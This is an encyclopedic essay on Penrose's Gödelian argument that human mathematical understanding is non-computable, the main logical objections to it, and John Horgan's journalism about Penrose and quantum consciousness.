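# John Horgan on Roger Penrose's Gödel argument against strong AI

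## Penrose's argument that no computer can understand mathematics as people do

Roger Penrose is a British mathematical physicist at the University of Oxford who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on black holes. In two books for general readers, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 shows that human understanding is beyond any computer. The philosopher John Lucas had made a similar argument in 1961, so the reasoning is usually called the Penrose–Lucas argument. The American science journalist John Horgan interviewed Penrose in 1989, opened his book *The End of Science* with the meeting, and has written ever since about Penrose's theory of the mind, which starts from Gödel's theorem.

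Penrose's target was strong AI, the view that thinking is computation, so that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. He also rejected a milder view that he associated with the philosopher John Searle, as Penrose (1990) explains in a summary of the first book. On Searle's view a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, but the simulation would not be conscious. *Shadows of the Mind* sorts the options into four, which the philosopher David Chalmers reproduces in a review of the book, Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*:

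- **A.** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computations is enough to produce conscious awareness. This is strong AI.
- **B.** The brain's physical action produces awareness. A computer can simulate that action, but the simulation produces no awareness. This is Searle's view.
- **C.** The right physical action produces awareness, and no computer can even simulate that action properly.
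- **D.** Nothing in science, physical or computational, can explain awareness.

Penrose holds C. Unlike B, C implies that conscious beings behave in some ways that no program will ever fully reproduce. It also requires something in the brain to be non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could reproduce it, however long it ran. This is different from being random or unpredictable, since a process can follow an exact mathematical law that no algorithm computes. Chalmers objects that the list combines two questions. A, B and C are about what produces awareness, while D is about what explains it, so a person could hold both C and D.

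To establish C, Penrose needed at least one thing that conscious people do and computers provably cannot. He chose mathematics.

### Gödel's theorem and the halting argument

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine could generate theorems one after another. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if it proves only truths. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form logicians now use, is that any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic has some arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor refute.

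Gödel showed how to build a true statement that a consistent formal system cannot prove. The logician Solomon Feferman sets out the construction in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), his review of *Shadows*. For a system F there is a statement about numbers, the Gödel sentence G(F), that is provably equivalent to the claim that F contains no proof of G(F). If F is consistent, it contains no such proof, so G(F) is true. The argument requires F to be consistent because an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including G(F).

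*Shadows* recasts this as a result about computations that never stop. A program that searches for an odd number divisible by four will run forever, and anyone can see why. Suppose mathematicians had a general procedure, A, for establishing that computations never stop. All the computations that act on a single whole number can be numbered, with C_q(n) standing for computation number q acting on the number n. Given q and n, the procedure must be sound, meaning that it stops only if C_q(n) never stops. It may fail to identify some computations that never stop.

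1. Give A the same number twice. If A(n,n) stops, then C_n(n) never stops.
2. A(n,n) depends on one number only, so it is itself somewhere in the numbered list. Let its place be k. Then A(n,n) and C_k(n) are the same computation, whatever n is.
3. Now let n be k. A(k,k) and C_k(k) are the same computation.
4. Suppose A(k,k) stops. By step 1, C_k(k) never stops. But C_k(k) *is* A(k,k), which has just stopped. That is a contradiction.
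5. So A(k,k) never stops, and neither does C_k(k).

Anyone who accepts A as sound and follows these steps knows that C_k(k) runs for ever. A does not produce this result, because it would have to stop to do so. Adding the missing result to A by hand does not help, because the patched procedure is a new one with a new k. Penrose concluded that human mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

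Few people dispute this much. The disagreement is over the word "knowably". The computer scientist Drew McDermott calls the argument convincing in an otherwise scathing review (McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*). In his reply to nine commentators on the book, Penrose (1996) remarked that none of them had challenged the conclusion.

### Who knows that the system is consistent?

The five steps show that if A is sound, C_k(k) never stops. Gödel's version shows that if F is consistent, G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too. As Feferman explains, Peano arithmetic already proves it for any system that contains Peano arithmetic, because Gödel's reasoning is ordinary arithmetic once one codes proofs as numbers. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency.

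So Gödel's reasoning alone gives the person no advantage over the system. The person gains one only by knowing that F is consistent, which the theorem does not show.

Hardly any mathematician doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and anyone sure of that can also be sure that its Gödel sentence is true. But a stronger formal theory can prove that sentence too, as the logician Peter Koellner explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018). Second-order arithmetic, which adds axioms about sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and a computer can generate its theorems because it is a formal system. Second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic can, and so on, so at each step some machine can prove the consistency statement that the person accepts.

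The argument works only if the person can tell whether *any* given system is consistent, including one complicated enough to match a human mind. Koellner illustrates how demanding this is with a system that takes one line to describe: Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that stayed open from 1859 until November 2026. If the hypothesis were false, Peano arithmetic could prove it false, so the combined system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody could tell whether the system was consistent. Someone who could judge every system correctly could also determine whether any given computation runs for ever, which no algorithm can do. An argument that starts by crediting people with this ability therefore assumes what Penrose set out to prove.

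Gödel himself was more careful. He held that his theorems establish that either no machine can match the mathematical powers of the human mind, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof can ever settle. He believed the first option but did not think he had proved it. Koellner formalizes the question in a theory of truth and provability with assumptions very generous to Penrose's side, including that an idealized mathematician knows every logical truth. Gödel's either-or claim is a theorem of that theory. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the theory also allows the idealized mind to be a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), and even to know that it is one, though it cannot know which one.

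Penrose knew of this way out and tried to close it in *Shadows*. He argued that if a formal system captured our reasoning, we could see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, since we would hardly rely on rules we thought dubious. Chalmers regards this as one of the least convincing parts of the book. A program that simulated a brain would look nothing like a list of axioms. One can always construct an equivalent list, but its rules might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

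Penrose replied that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible, but asked whether it was plausible. Such an algorithm would have to handle questions beyond the usual axioms of set theory, which played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thought natural selection was more likely to have favoured a general capacity to understand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who shared a panel with Penrose in 2016, was surprised to hear him offer to drop Gödel and rely on evolution instead. Aaronson replied in *Can computers become conscious?* that claims that something could not have evolved "have a poor track record in biology". The evolutionary argument is also weaker than the Gödel argument, because it can at most make it likely that the mind is not a computer, which the Gödel argument was meant to prove.

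The simple version of the argument was enough to convince Penrose. He recalls sitting in on a logic course at Cambridge in 1952–53, as a graduate student whose views were then close to strong AI. He had worried that Gödel had found truths inaccessible to human reason. He learned instead that one can go beyond any system of rules, provided one can trust the rules, and this turned him against the computational view for good. That proviso is the entire objection described above, and Penrose was aware of it but did not think it weakened the case much.

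### The new argument

Near the end of its third chapter, *Shadows* gives another argument, which most reviewers missed. It does not require anyone to inspect a system and find it sound. Suppose F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians, which Penrose abbreviates as "I am F". A mathematician could then reason as follows.

1. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof. If those methods are F, then F is sound.
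2. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. On the supposition, the statement is true, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound.
3. F′ is therefore consistent, its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But the mathematician has just arrived at G(F′), using only ordinary methods of proof and the supposition "I am F". Those are exactly the resources of F′.
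5. So F′ both can and cannot reach G(F′). The supposition is false, and the same goes for any other system in place of F.

Chalmers reconstructs the argument with a stronger premise, that the mathematician *knows* which system she is. The argument would then show that nobody could ever discover, even by studying the brain, that some particular system F captured their reasoning. Penrose replied that he only needs to suppose that she is F. If so, the argument would rule out her being any such system, known or not. Either way the argument troubled Chalmers, who could find no quick refutation.

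Chalmers settled on a flaw in step 1, the assumption that mathematicians know for certain that they are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction without any mention of computers. His argument applies to any reasoner who can do arithmetic, can tell what it believes, and knows that it draws the obvious consequences of its beliefs. Gödel's technique yields a sentence S equivalent to "this reasoner does not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, it would believe that it does not believe S. Being aware of its own beliefs, it would also believe that it does believe S, which is a contradiction. The reasoner can work this out. If it is also certain that it believes no contradictions, it infers that it does not believe S. But that is S, so it now believes S and therefore believes a contradiction.

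Even a non-computable mind would run into the same contradiction if it were equally certain of its own soundness. Penrose's contradiction in step 5 therefore need not count against "I am F", because one can give up the certainty instead. Chalmers concludes that perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose thought this far too drastic, since mathematicians plainly do trust their methods of proof. He said the trouble comes from letting the reasoner judge every kind of statement. If it judges only statements that a specified computation never stops, the paradox goes away, because S is not a statement of that kind. He gave the example of an imaginary reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This reasoner can privately reflect, without contradiction, that it is always right. He argued that Chalmers's objection does not apply if "sound" in the new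 argument means only "right about which computations never stop".

The example shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, but not that human beings are entitled to the same trust, and the imaginary reasoner is non-computable by construction. Step 4 is also open to question. The argument needs F′ to reason with "I am F", which, unlike G(F′), is not a statement of the permitted kind. Penrose granted that one might worry about how such a statement could enter a formal system, and referred readers back to the book.

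Logicians have since tried to write the argument out in full. It needs a notion of truth that applies to statements which themselves mention truth, and such notions are known for producing paradoxes like "this sentence is false." Koellner's second paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), builds a system with a workable notion of this kind and finds Penrose's argument invalid there. The system can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine. Another paper, *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalization. It finds a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only because of a feature the paper calls pathological. These results leave Penrose's conclusion unproven but do not refute it.

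### Mathematicians make mistakes

AI researchers have tended to be impatient with Penrose's argument because they never supposed that a thinking machine would be infallible. McDermott points to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, which mathematicians accepted until an error came to light in 1890. If human mathematicians are not sound, Gödel's theorem does not apply to them, and an equally fallible program could be just as good at mathematics.

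McDermott adds a point that also applies to the new argument. The exact rules a computer follows govern how one state of the machine leads to the next, and are not axioms about the subject the machine is discussing. A program that answered every question with "P and not-P" would still be running on consistent rules. So a mathematician who learned that a certain program underlay her thinking would have no reason to believe that all its conclusions were true, and step 1 fails.

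The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a related objection to the first book, using chess as an example. No practical algorithm is guaranteed to checkmate its opponent, yet ordinary chess programs beat nearly everyone. They are algorithms for playing legal chess that happen to play it very well. Dennett (1989) suggests in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind* that the brain could likewise be running algorithms for staying alive that happen to be superb, though not foolproof, at recognizing mathematical truths. A proof that no algorithm is guaranteed to recognize them all would not rule this out.

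Aaronson applies this to judgments of consistency. He would bet his left leg that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and he thinks standard set theory seems all right. He says "Beats me" about set theory with one of the most powerful known extra axioms. Gödel's theorem does not stop a program from using the same trial and error he uses to make these guesses. Alan Turing gave essentially the same answer in 1950.

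Penrose replies that mathematicians' errors do not matter because they can correct them. He says he was always concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle, measured against an ideal standard of proof. Denying that such a standard exists, he argues, attacks mathematics and most of science with it. This answers someone who thinks mathematical reasoning is fundamentally unsound. It is less effective against McDermott or Dennett, who need only say that actual mathematicians approximate the ideal. Penrose allowed that this "may perhaps seem not unreasonable", but asked how a purely computational being could have any access to a non-computational ideal. Dennett's chess programs suggest one answer, since they come close to perfect play without containing an algorithm for it.

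Even if Penrose's argument showed that mathematical insight is non-computable, he would still have to connect that with consciousness. He looked for the link in undiscovered quantum physics at work inside brain cells. Chalmers asks why quantum processes should give rise to an inner life any more than computations do. Aaronson thinks a device that could solve non-computable problems would be just as "robotic" as an ordinary computer.

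### Where logicians stand

Most logicians and philosophers who have written on the argument reject it, and their prior views about minds do not fully explain why. Martin Davis, a logician who believed that human brains cannot escape incompleteness, rejected Penrose's claims on technical grounds, according to *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of his work. Feferman also rejected the argument, although he was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible. He listed a string of technical errors in *Shadows*, most of which Penrose accepted, but judged that they did not affect the main line of reasoning. He objected that this reasoning gave him no further grounds for a view he already held.

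McDermott, Chalmers and Koellner disagree about where the argument goes wrong. McDermott rejects the idea that mathematicians are sound. Chalmers is willing to grant that they are, but denies that they can be certain of it. Koellner thinks the simpler argument goes wrong when it moves from "no machine that we know ourselves to be" to "no machine", and that the new argument goes wrong in how it handles truth. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) rates the new argument the most sophisticated and promising of its kind, but reports that it fails in Koellner's system.

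Recent work has not strengthened Penrose's case. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), which applies Gödel-style reasoning to AI for a different purpose, calls his argument "quite contested" and cites as a core objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still lists the argument among the objections to conscious computers, with those on which no Turing machine could be conscious.

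*Provability of Consistency*, a November 2026 paper by the logician Sergei Artemov, challenges the premise that a system cannot establish its own consistency, which nearly everyone else had left alone. Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the formula Gödel used captures what consistency means. That formula covers everything Peano arithmetic treats as a number, and the axioms are too weak to exclude strange "infinite" numbers that code no real proof. Artemov instead describes a recipe that takes any actual derivation and produces a proof that it does not end in a contradiction, and he shows that Peano arithmetic can verify that the recipe always works. He takes this to undercut the Penrose–Lucas argument, because the machine can now establish its own consistency. This seriously weakens the version in which people simply see that a system is consistent and the system cannot. It does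 not affect the halting version, because Artemov agrees that Peano arithmetic still does not prove Gödel's formula, and in the same way procedure A still never stops on the pair (k,k). Answering that version still requires the older objection: people know that C_k(k) runs for ever only if they know that A is sound.

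## The 1989 interview and its retelling in The End of Science

John Horgan studied English and then journalism at Columbia University and wrote for *Scientific American* from 1986 to 1997, according to the author's note at the bookseller Powell's. He has taught at the Stevens Institute of Technology since 2005, and his first book, *The End of Science* (1996), became a bestseller and was translated into 13 languages, according to *About John Horgan*, a page on his website.

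### The meeting in Syracuse

Penrose was 58 and on leave from Oxford when Horgan interviewed him at Syracuse University in upstate New York. *Scientific American* ran the resulting profile, Horgan's *Quantum Consciousness* (1989), that November. Penrose picked Horgan up from the airport and had trouble finding the way back to campus. In his office they found an aerosol can of toy foam string labeled "Superstring", a joke about superstring theory, which holds that matter ultimately consists of unimaginably small strings. Penrose did not believe the theory, saying, "It's just not the way I'd expect the answer to be." Horgan remarks that when Penrose says "the answer", one pictures the words in capital letters.

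Penrose told Horgan he agreed with Plato that mathematical truth exists "out there", independent of the physical world and of human thought, and that scientists discover it rather than invent it. He also thought that a genuine discovery should feel right and be beautiful. These convictions make it natural to say that mathematicians *see* truths that can't be proved from a given set of axioms, and Penrose's case against strong AI relies on that kind of seeing.

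Most of the profile is about physics. Quantum mechanics describes a small system, such as a group of atoms, as a superposition of several possible states, but a physicist who measures the system finds only one. Penrose disliked the idea that observation causes this change. He also thought that if quantum mechanics held without exception, people looking at a cricket ball on a lawn should see a blur of many balls. He proposed that gravity reduces the states to one, an idea usually called objective reduction. As the superposed states evolve, their arrangements of matter and energy differ more and more, and once the difference becomes gravitationally significant, they collapse into a single state. In the brain, several superposed states would each perform a calculation of sorts. Their collapse would alter the neural structure and coincide with a mental event, such as, in Horgan's examples, understanding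 a theorem or deciding not to tip a waiter.

Horgan then reports Penrose's claim that no computer "now conceived" could replicate this process, but he does not explain why. A quantum computer also uses superposed states that each carry out a calculation, and an ordinary computer can eventually compute anything a quantum computer can. Penrose therefore needed the collapse itself to be non-computable. He based that idea on Gödel's theorem rather than on physics, so the profile's readers depended heavily on its account of the theorem.

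Penrose told Horgan that these ideas did not yet deserve to be called theories and that he preferred the word "suggestions".

### How the profile explains Gödel's theorem

Horgan begins with Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can solve certain kinds of mathematical problems. He says Penrose relates this to Gödel's theorem, which states that any mathematical system "always contains self-evident truths" that its axioms cannot prove. He writes that the human mind, unlike a rule-bound computer, can comprehend these truths.

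This differs from the theorem in two important ways and one minor one. The minor difference is the word "any", since the theorem does not apply to every system. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, for example, contains too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply, and its axioms settle every question one can state in its language.

More seriously, Horgan leaves out the condition that the system must be consistent. A system's Gödel sentence amounts to the claim that the system does not prove that sentence. An inconsistent system does prove it, so the sentence is false. Even an expert can mistake an inconsistent system for a consistent one. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system on axioms that seemed to him to be plain truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. A logician of the 1890s who knew Gödel's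 method and trusted Frege's axioms would have been wrongly confident that the Gödel sentence for Frege's system was true.

The second serious difference is the word "self-evident". A Gödel sentence written out in full is an enormous statement about whole numbers, and nobody could see that it is true by looking at it. People accept it because they already accept that the system is consistent, which is the step Penrose's critics question. If the unprovable truths were self-evident, the critics' objection would have no force. Readers of the profile therefore see a version of the argument that assumes its weakest step.

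It is hard to tell whether the phrase was Penrose's or Horgan's. The profile credits Penrose with connecting computability to Gödel, but the definition of the theorem is in a subordinate clause that could be Horgan's gloss. In *The End of Science*, Horgan uses the same adjective when describing Penrose's Platonism, writing that for Penrose genuine truths have a self-evident quality that makes them feel like revelations. So Horgan may have applied to the theorem a word that described Penrose's general attitude to truth.

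The profile quotes no critics. Besides Penrose, it quotes only the physicist John Wheeler, who calls Penrose a "master" at exploiting the power of mathematics. Wheeler's praise is for Penrose's earlier work and doesn't address whether computers can think. Penrose did have critics, including Dennett, who published his review of *The Emperor's New Mind* the same year.

Horgan returned to the Gödel step in one sentence of a 2016 column, *The Mind–Body Problem, Scientific Regress and "Woo"*, writing that Penrose relied on "his interpretation" of the theorem, together with introspection into his own brilliant mind, to argue that consciousness must involve "non-deterministic" quantum effects. The words "his interpretation" distance Horgan somewhat from the argument, though he does not say what is wrong with the interpretation. "Non-deterministic" is a slip, because Penrose needed a process that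 no algorithm can reproduce. Collapse in standard quantum mechanics is already non-deterministic, so if that were all he needed, he would have had no reason to look for new physics.

### The meeting retold

Horgan opens *The End of Science* with the trip to Syracuse. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ in detail.

| | Profile, November 1989 | *The End of Science*, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
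| Date | September | Summer of 1989 |
| The can | Penrose finds it and chuckles | Penrose presses the button and a lime-green strand shoots across the room |
| Superstrings | Not how he would expect the answer to be | The same remark, after "It couldn't be right" |
| Will people find the answer? | "I guess I rather do" believe so | "I don't think we're close", but things could move fast |
| What might be "too pessimistic" | Believing that humans will discover the ultimate answer | Suggesting that there is an answer |
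| Horgan's opinion of the scheme | None stated | Vague, convoluted and without evidence |

The dates are compatible, because most of September falls in the astronomical summer, but Penrose's answer differs between the two accounts. In the profile, he more or less agrees that humans will one day find the answer to everything, and Horgan adds in brackets that it will be humans and not computers. In the book, Penrose commits only to the view that an answer exists, and Horgan drops the remark about computers. The book's longer version may be closer to what Penrose said, because a magazine page has little room for a hesitant reply.

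The book differs most from the profile in its verdict. At the start of *The End of Science*, Horgan calls Penrose's scheme "vague, convoluted, utterly unsupported by evidence from physics or neuroscience". He adds that if it proved right in any sense it would be a monumental achievement, because it would unify physics and solve the problem of how mind relates to matter. He recalls thinking that the ambition alone made Penrose a good subject for a profile. The profile contains none of this criticism. Later in the same chapter, Horgan explains that he had first planned a series of portraits that left readers to judge, but then decided to give up any pretence of journalistic objectivity.

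The verdict applies to the physics. In these pages, Horgan says Penrose believes that present-day science cannot account for consciousness and is looking for the missing piece between quantum mechanics and general relativity. He does not mention that Penrose reached this position through Gödel's theorem. A lack of evidence from neuroscience would not be an objection to a mathematical argument anyway, so Horgan does not judge the Gödel step in the opening of the book.

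The remark about pessimism stayed with Horgan. He asked Penrose why a truth seeker should find it pessimistic to think that the truth is attainable. Penrose replied that solving mysteries is wonderful and that it would be "rather boring" if they were all solved. Until then Horgan had assumed that science was open-ended, and he writes that Penrose's mixture of earnestness and ambivalence made him reconsider. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci begins his column *Is Science Going To End?* by quoting this passage.

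Horgan was less hopeful than Penrose. He concluded that the great era of discovery was probably over and that science might be unable to answer the deepest remaining questions. In its review of the book, *Publishers Weekly* lists Penrose among the more optimistic interviewees, along with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superintelligent robots. Penrose and Moravec disagreed completely about machines, but both thought that much remained to be discovered or built.

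Penrose returns in the chapter on neuroscience. In *Hitting Buffers* (2015), a review of the 2015 edition, John Harney reports that Penrose told Horgan a computer capable of thought would have to use mechanisms related to quantum mechanics, but in the form of a deeper theory not yet discovered. This view is less hostile to artificial minds than his reputation suggests, because his argument is directed at computation, and a machine that exploited non-computable physics would not be a computer in Turing's sense. The profile's phrase "now conceived" also allows for such a machine. Harney mentions no comment by Horgan on the Gödel argument.

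A reviewer in the *Wilson Quarterly* thought that Horgan's likes and dislikes showed, and contrasted his aversion to the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and the philosopher Karl Popper with his "deference" to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and to Penrose. Deference is hard to see in the words Horgan used about Penrose's theory, but it fits his questioning better. Horgan asked Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be refutable, whether that doctrine was itself refutable. He doesn't ask Penrose a comparable question, such as how people know that their own reasoning is consistent, in either account of the Syracuse meeting. He asks about the end of science instead, and admires Penrose for thinking before he answers.

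### Ironic science

In *The End of Science*, Horgan calls work like Penrose's "ironic science", meaning speculation that no test can decide and that therefore never converges on the truth. The term comes from literary criticism. As a student, Horgan was up late reading yet another interpretation of James Joyce's *Ulysses* when he lost patience with arguments that nobody could settle. Science appealed to him because it rejects theories that fail a test. He came to think that some ambitious scientists, unable to surpass Darwin or Einstein by ordinary means, were doing something closer to literary criticism, offering opinions that are at best interesting and provoke further comment.

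Horgan counted Penrose's theory of the mind as an example of ironic science. In a January 2015 column, *What Is "Ironic Science"?*, he recalls citing the "musings on consciousness" of Penrose and of Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, in an essay for *The New York Times*. That essay, *Science Set Free From Truth* (1996), asks whether a computer could think. Minsky says of course, Penrose says no, and Horgan writes that the real answer is "Who knows?" He reasons that science has no access to anyone's subjective life, so no observation can settle whether a machine thinks.

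On this view strong AI and Penrose's denial of it are equally ironic, and Horgan sides with neither. But his reason applies only to the question of whether a machine has experiences. Penrose also argued that conscious mathematicians can do things no program can. That claim is hard to test for a different reason, because a program can reproduce any finite record of a mathematician's output, if only by storing it. The case for the claim therefore depends on whether the Gödel argument is valid, which logicians can examine without access to anyone's inner life.

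Horgan's label "ironic science" fits the physics in Penrose's proposal least well. His favourite example of ironic science was superstring theory, because testing it directly would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light-years around. Penrose placed the gravitational collapse of quantum states somewhere between the scale of atoms and that of everyday objects, where experimenters can hope to look for it. Detecting it would still leave open whether it has anything to do with consciousness.

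Horgan thought that ironic science, at its best, keeps people in awe of the universe, as great literature does. He was less comfortable about his own part in promoting it. In a passage of the book that he reposted after the 2015 edition as *Einstein, "The Anxiety of Influence" and "The End of Science"*, he writes that journalists, "myself included", had won quantum theories of consciousness a much larger audience than their poor standing among neuroscientists justified. He does not name the 1989 profile there, but it was titled *Quantum Consciousness* and quoted nobody who doubted the idea.

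### Gödel as a limit on knowledge

Gödel appears in the opening chapter of *The End of Science*, a few pages after Penrose, in a list of discoveries that limit science. Relativity prevents signals from traveling faster than light, quantum mechanics makes knowledge of the very small uncertain, and chaos theory rules out many predictions. Horgan writes that Gödel's theorem denies us "a complete, consistent mathematical description of reality". He does not contrast this with Penrose's use of the same theorem as evidence that human understanding exceeds any set of rules.

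His sentence includes the consistency condition that the profile left out, and on a narrow reading it is correct. Nobody can write down a consistent list of axioms that settles every question of arithmetic, so no such list can completely describe a reality that includes arithmetic.

It is much less clear that this limits what scientists can discover about nature. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. Anyone can know these rules completely, yet no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Similarly, physicists could know all the basic laws and still be unable to prove some of their consequences. Horgan's thesis concerns the basic laws. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997), he granted some validity to the objection that science resembles chess, where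 a few rules allow a virtually infinite number of games, but he treated it as a point about applied science.

The theorem also does not show that any particular truth of arithmetic is permanently unknowable to people. For every consistent system the theorem covers, there are truths it cannot prove, but a stronger system can prove any given one of them. Concluding that some truths are permanently beyond human knowledge requires assuming that a single formal system contains everything people could ever prove, and Penrose rejects that assumption. His own argument assumes instead that people can recognize the consistency of any system that might match them. The theorem does not establish either assumption.

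Gödel stated that either no machine can match the mind's mathematical powers or some problems are beyond any human proof, and his theorem by itself does not decide between the two. Penrose chose the first alternative. Horgan's talk of what the theorem "denies us" leans towards the second, though he never argues for it.

The last reason Horgan listed for expecting human understanding to reach a limit was more direct. He thought people had evolved by natural selection to breed, not to discover deep truths. Penrose again drew the opposite conclusion, since he thought evolution had favoured a general capacity to understand. Neither man had much evidence about what evolution could have produced.

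Horgan soon dropped Gödel's theorem from the list. He repeated the other items almost word for word in *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?* (published by the American Physical Society in December 1996), in a lecture at McGill University the following month, and in the 1997 essay. He gave no reason for the omission, and he kept the sentence about Gödel when he posted the passage from the book after 2015. His case for the end of science hardly depended on the theorem, since he told the McGill audience that the greatest barrier to further discovery was how much scientists had already found out.

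## Horgan on quantum consciousness, 1994 to 2024

When Penrose described his ideas to Horgan in 1989, he could not say where in the brain the quantum events took place. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. He had argued since the 1980s that they process information. Hameroff recalls on his university website that when someone asked how that would explain consciousness, he had to admit he did not know, and the questioner referred him to Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*.

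Hameroff estimated that microtubules could give a single neuron as much computing power as the usual figures give for the whole brain. But if Penrose was right about Gödel, no amount of computation could produce understanding. Penrose had a physical process that might go beyond computation, but he had identified no structure in the brain where it could occur. In the early 1990s they combined their ideas as orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

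### From collapse to awareness

A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 25 nanometres wide, with walls of a protein called tubulin. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, describe what they think happens there:

1. Each tubulin has a dipole, an electric or magnetic orientation that can point either of two ways. The two directions serve as the 0 and 1 of a computer.
2. A tubulin can also be in a superposition of both. Vast numbers of tubulins, in many neurons, enter one joint superposition and carry out a quantum computation.
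3. The two orientations put the atomic nuclei in slightly different places, about one nuclear diameter apart. Mass in different places curves space-time differently, so the superposition includes two slightly different space-times.
4. The superposition is unstable. It lasts on average for a time τ ≈ ħ/E_G, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. E_G measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements of mass, roughly the energy it would take to pull one away from the other against gravity. The more mass is displaced, the sooner the collapse.
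5. At the collapse one arrangement survives. A moment of awareness occurs, and the surviving tubulin states influence whether the neurons fire.

Under this formula, a lone electron could stay superposed for thousands of years, while a cat would collapse at once. Such collapses happen everywhere in nature, and Hameroff and Penrose regard each as a brief moment of "proto-consciousness" without content. The collapses amount to a thought only in an organized system isolated from its surroundings, hence the term "orchestrated". Step 5 is an added assumption that the physics does not require, and it is the one Chalmers questioned.

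The original theory proposed about 40 collapses a second, to match a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. Each superposition then had to last 25 milliseconds, which takes about 20 billion tubulins, according to Ma and Wang (2026) in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose proposed much faster collapses. The slow rhythm would now be a beat, like the throb of two notes slightly out of tune. For example, vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz produce 40 beats a second. A superposition would then be easier to preserve, because it would need to survive for only about a ten-millionth of a second. But it would be much harder to assemble, because a shorter life requires a larger E_G, and Ma and Wang put the number of tubulins at about 10¹⁵.

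### Why randomness would not be enough

In 2016, Horgan mistakenly wrote "non-deterministic" where Penrose needed "non-computable". The difference matters because the random collapses of standard quantum mechanics would not have helped Penrose, since a computer with a source of random numbers can answer no more mathematical questions than one without.

Suppose a computer that tosses a fair coin could determine whether any given computation runs forever, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right. An ordinary computer could simulate it by working through the possible sequences of tosses, shortest first. It would add up the probabilities of the sequences leading to "yes" and those leading to "no", and stop when either total passed one half. The wrong answer's total can never exceed one third, so the ordinary computer would always be right. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can always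 determine whether a computation runs forever, so a coin-tossing computer with this accuracy is also impossible. The same applies to quantum randomness, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities.

A real coin tossed forever would almost certainly produce a series of heads and tails that no program could print. In that sense, randomness escapes computation. But the series carries no information about which mathematical statements are true, and Penrose was trying to explain how mathematicians recognize truths.

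Hameroff and Penrose draw the distinction themselves, warning that contact with the environment would make the outcome of a collapse random and so hide any "non-random (albeit non-computable)" influence on it. The brain therefore has to keep its superpositions isolated, both so that they last until gravity collapses them and so that randomness doesn't hide the non-computable influence.

Hameroff and Penrose do not say what that influence is. In the theory's present form, collapse happens at a random moment, any computer can calculate the average timing from a formula, and "some non-computational new physics" selects the result. Physicists may be able to test the formula. Hameroff and Penrose suggest holding a crystal a hundredth of a millimetre across in two places at once, a nuclear diameter apart, for seconds or minutes. If the timing of its collapse matched the formula, Penrose would have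 made a great discovery about gravity, but he would still have no evidence that collapse does anything a computer cannot.

### Tucson, 1994

Horgan heard Penrose present the theory in April 1994, at a conference on consciousness that Hameroff had organized in Tucson, Arizona. Horgan (1994) covered the meeting for *Scientific American* that July and called Hameroff an "aging hipster". He wrote about the meeting at greater length in a chapter of *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999), and an abridged version of that chapter appears in Horgan (2016), in *Flashback*.

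Hameroff welcomed the crowd with "Wow, this is just like Woodstock!" One speaker described sharing hallucinations with a friend after they smoked toad venom. Another said that human thoughts are fluctuations in the vacuum energy of the universe, which is really God. Penrose repeated his argument from Gödel's theorem and said that his own mathematics came from sudden intuitions. He concluded that explaining the mind's creativity required a new physical theory, whose effects might occur in microtubules.

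Horgan reports the Gödel step without judging it. The replies he records concern the proposed link between quantum mechanics and consciousness. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who was working with Francis Crick to find the brain activity that accompanies consciousness, joked that the quantum theorists had found two mysteries and inferred that they must be connected. Other sceptics said that the quantum effects in question generally appear only at temperatures far below that of a living brain.

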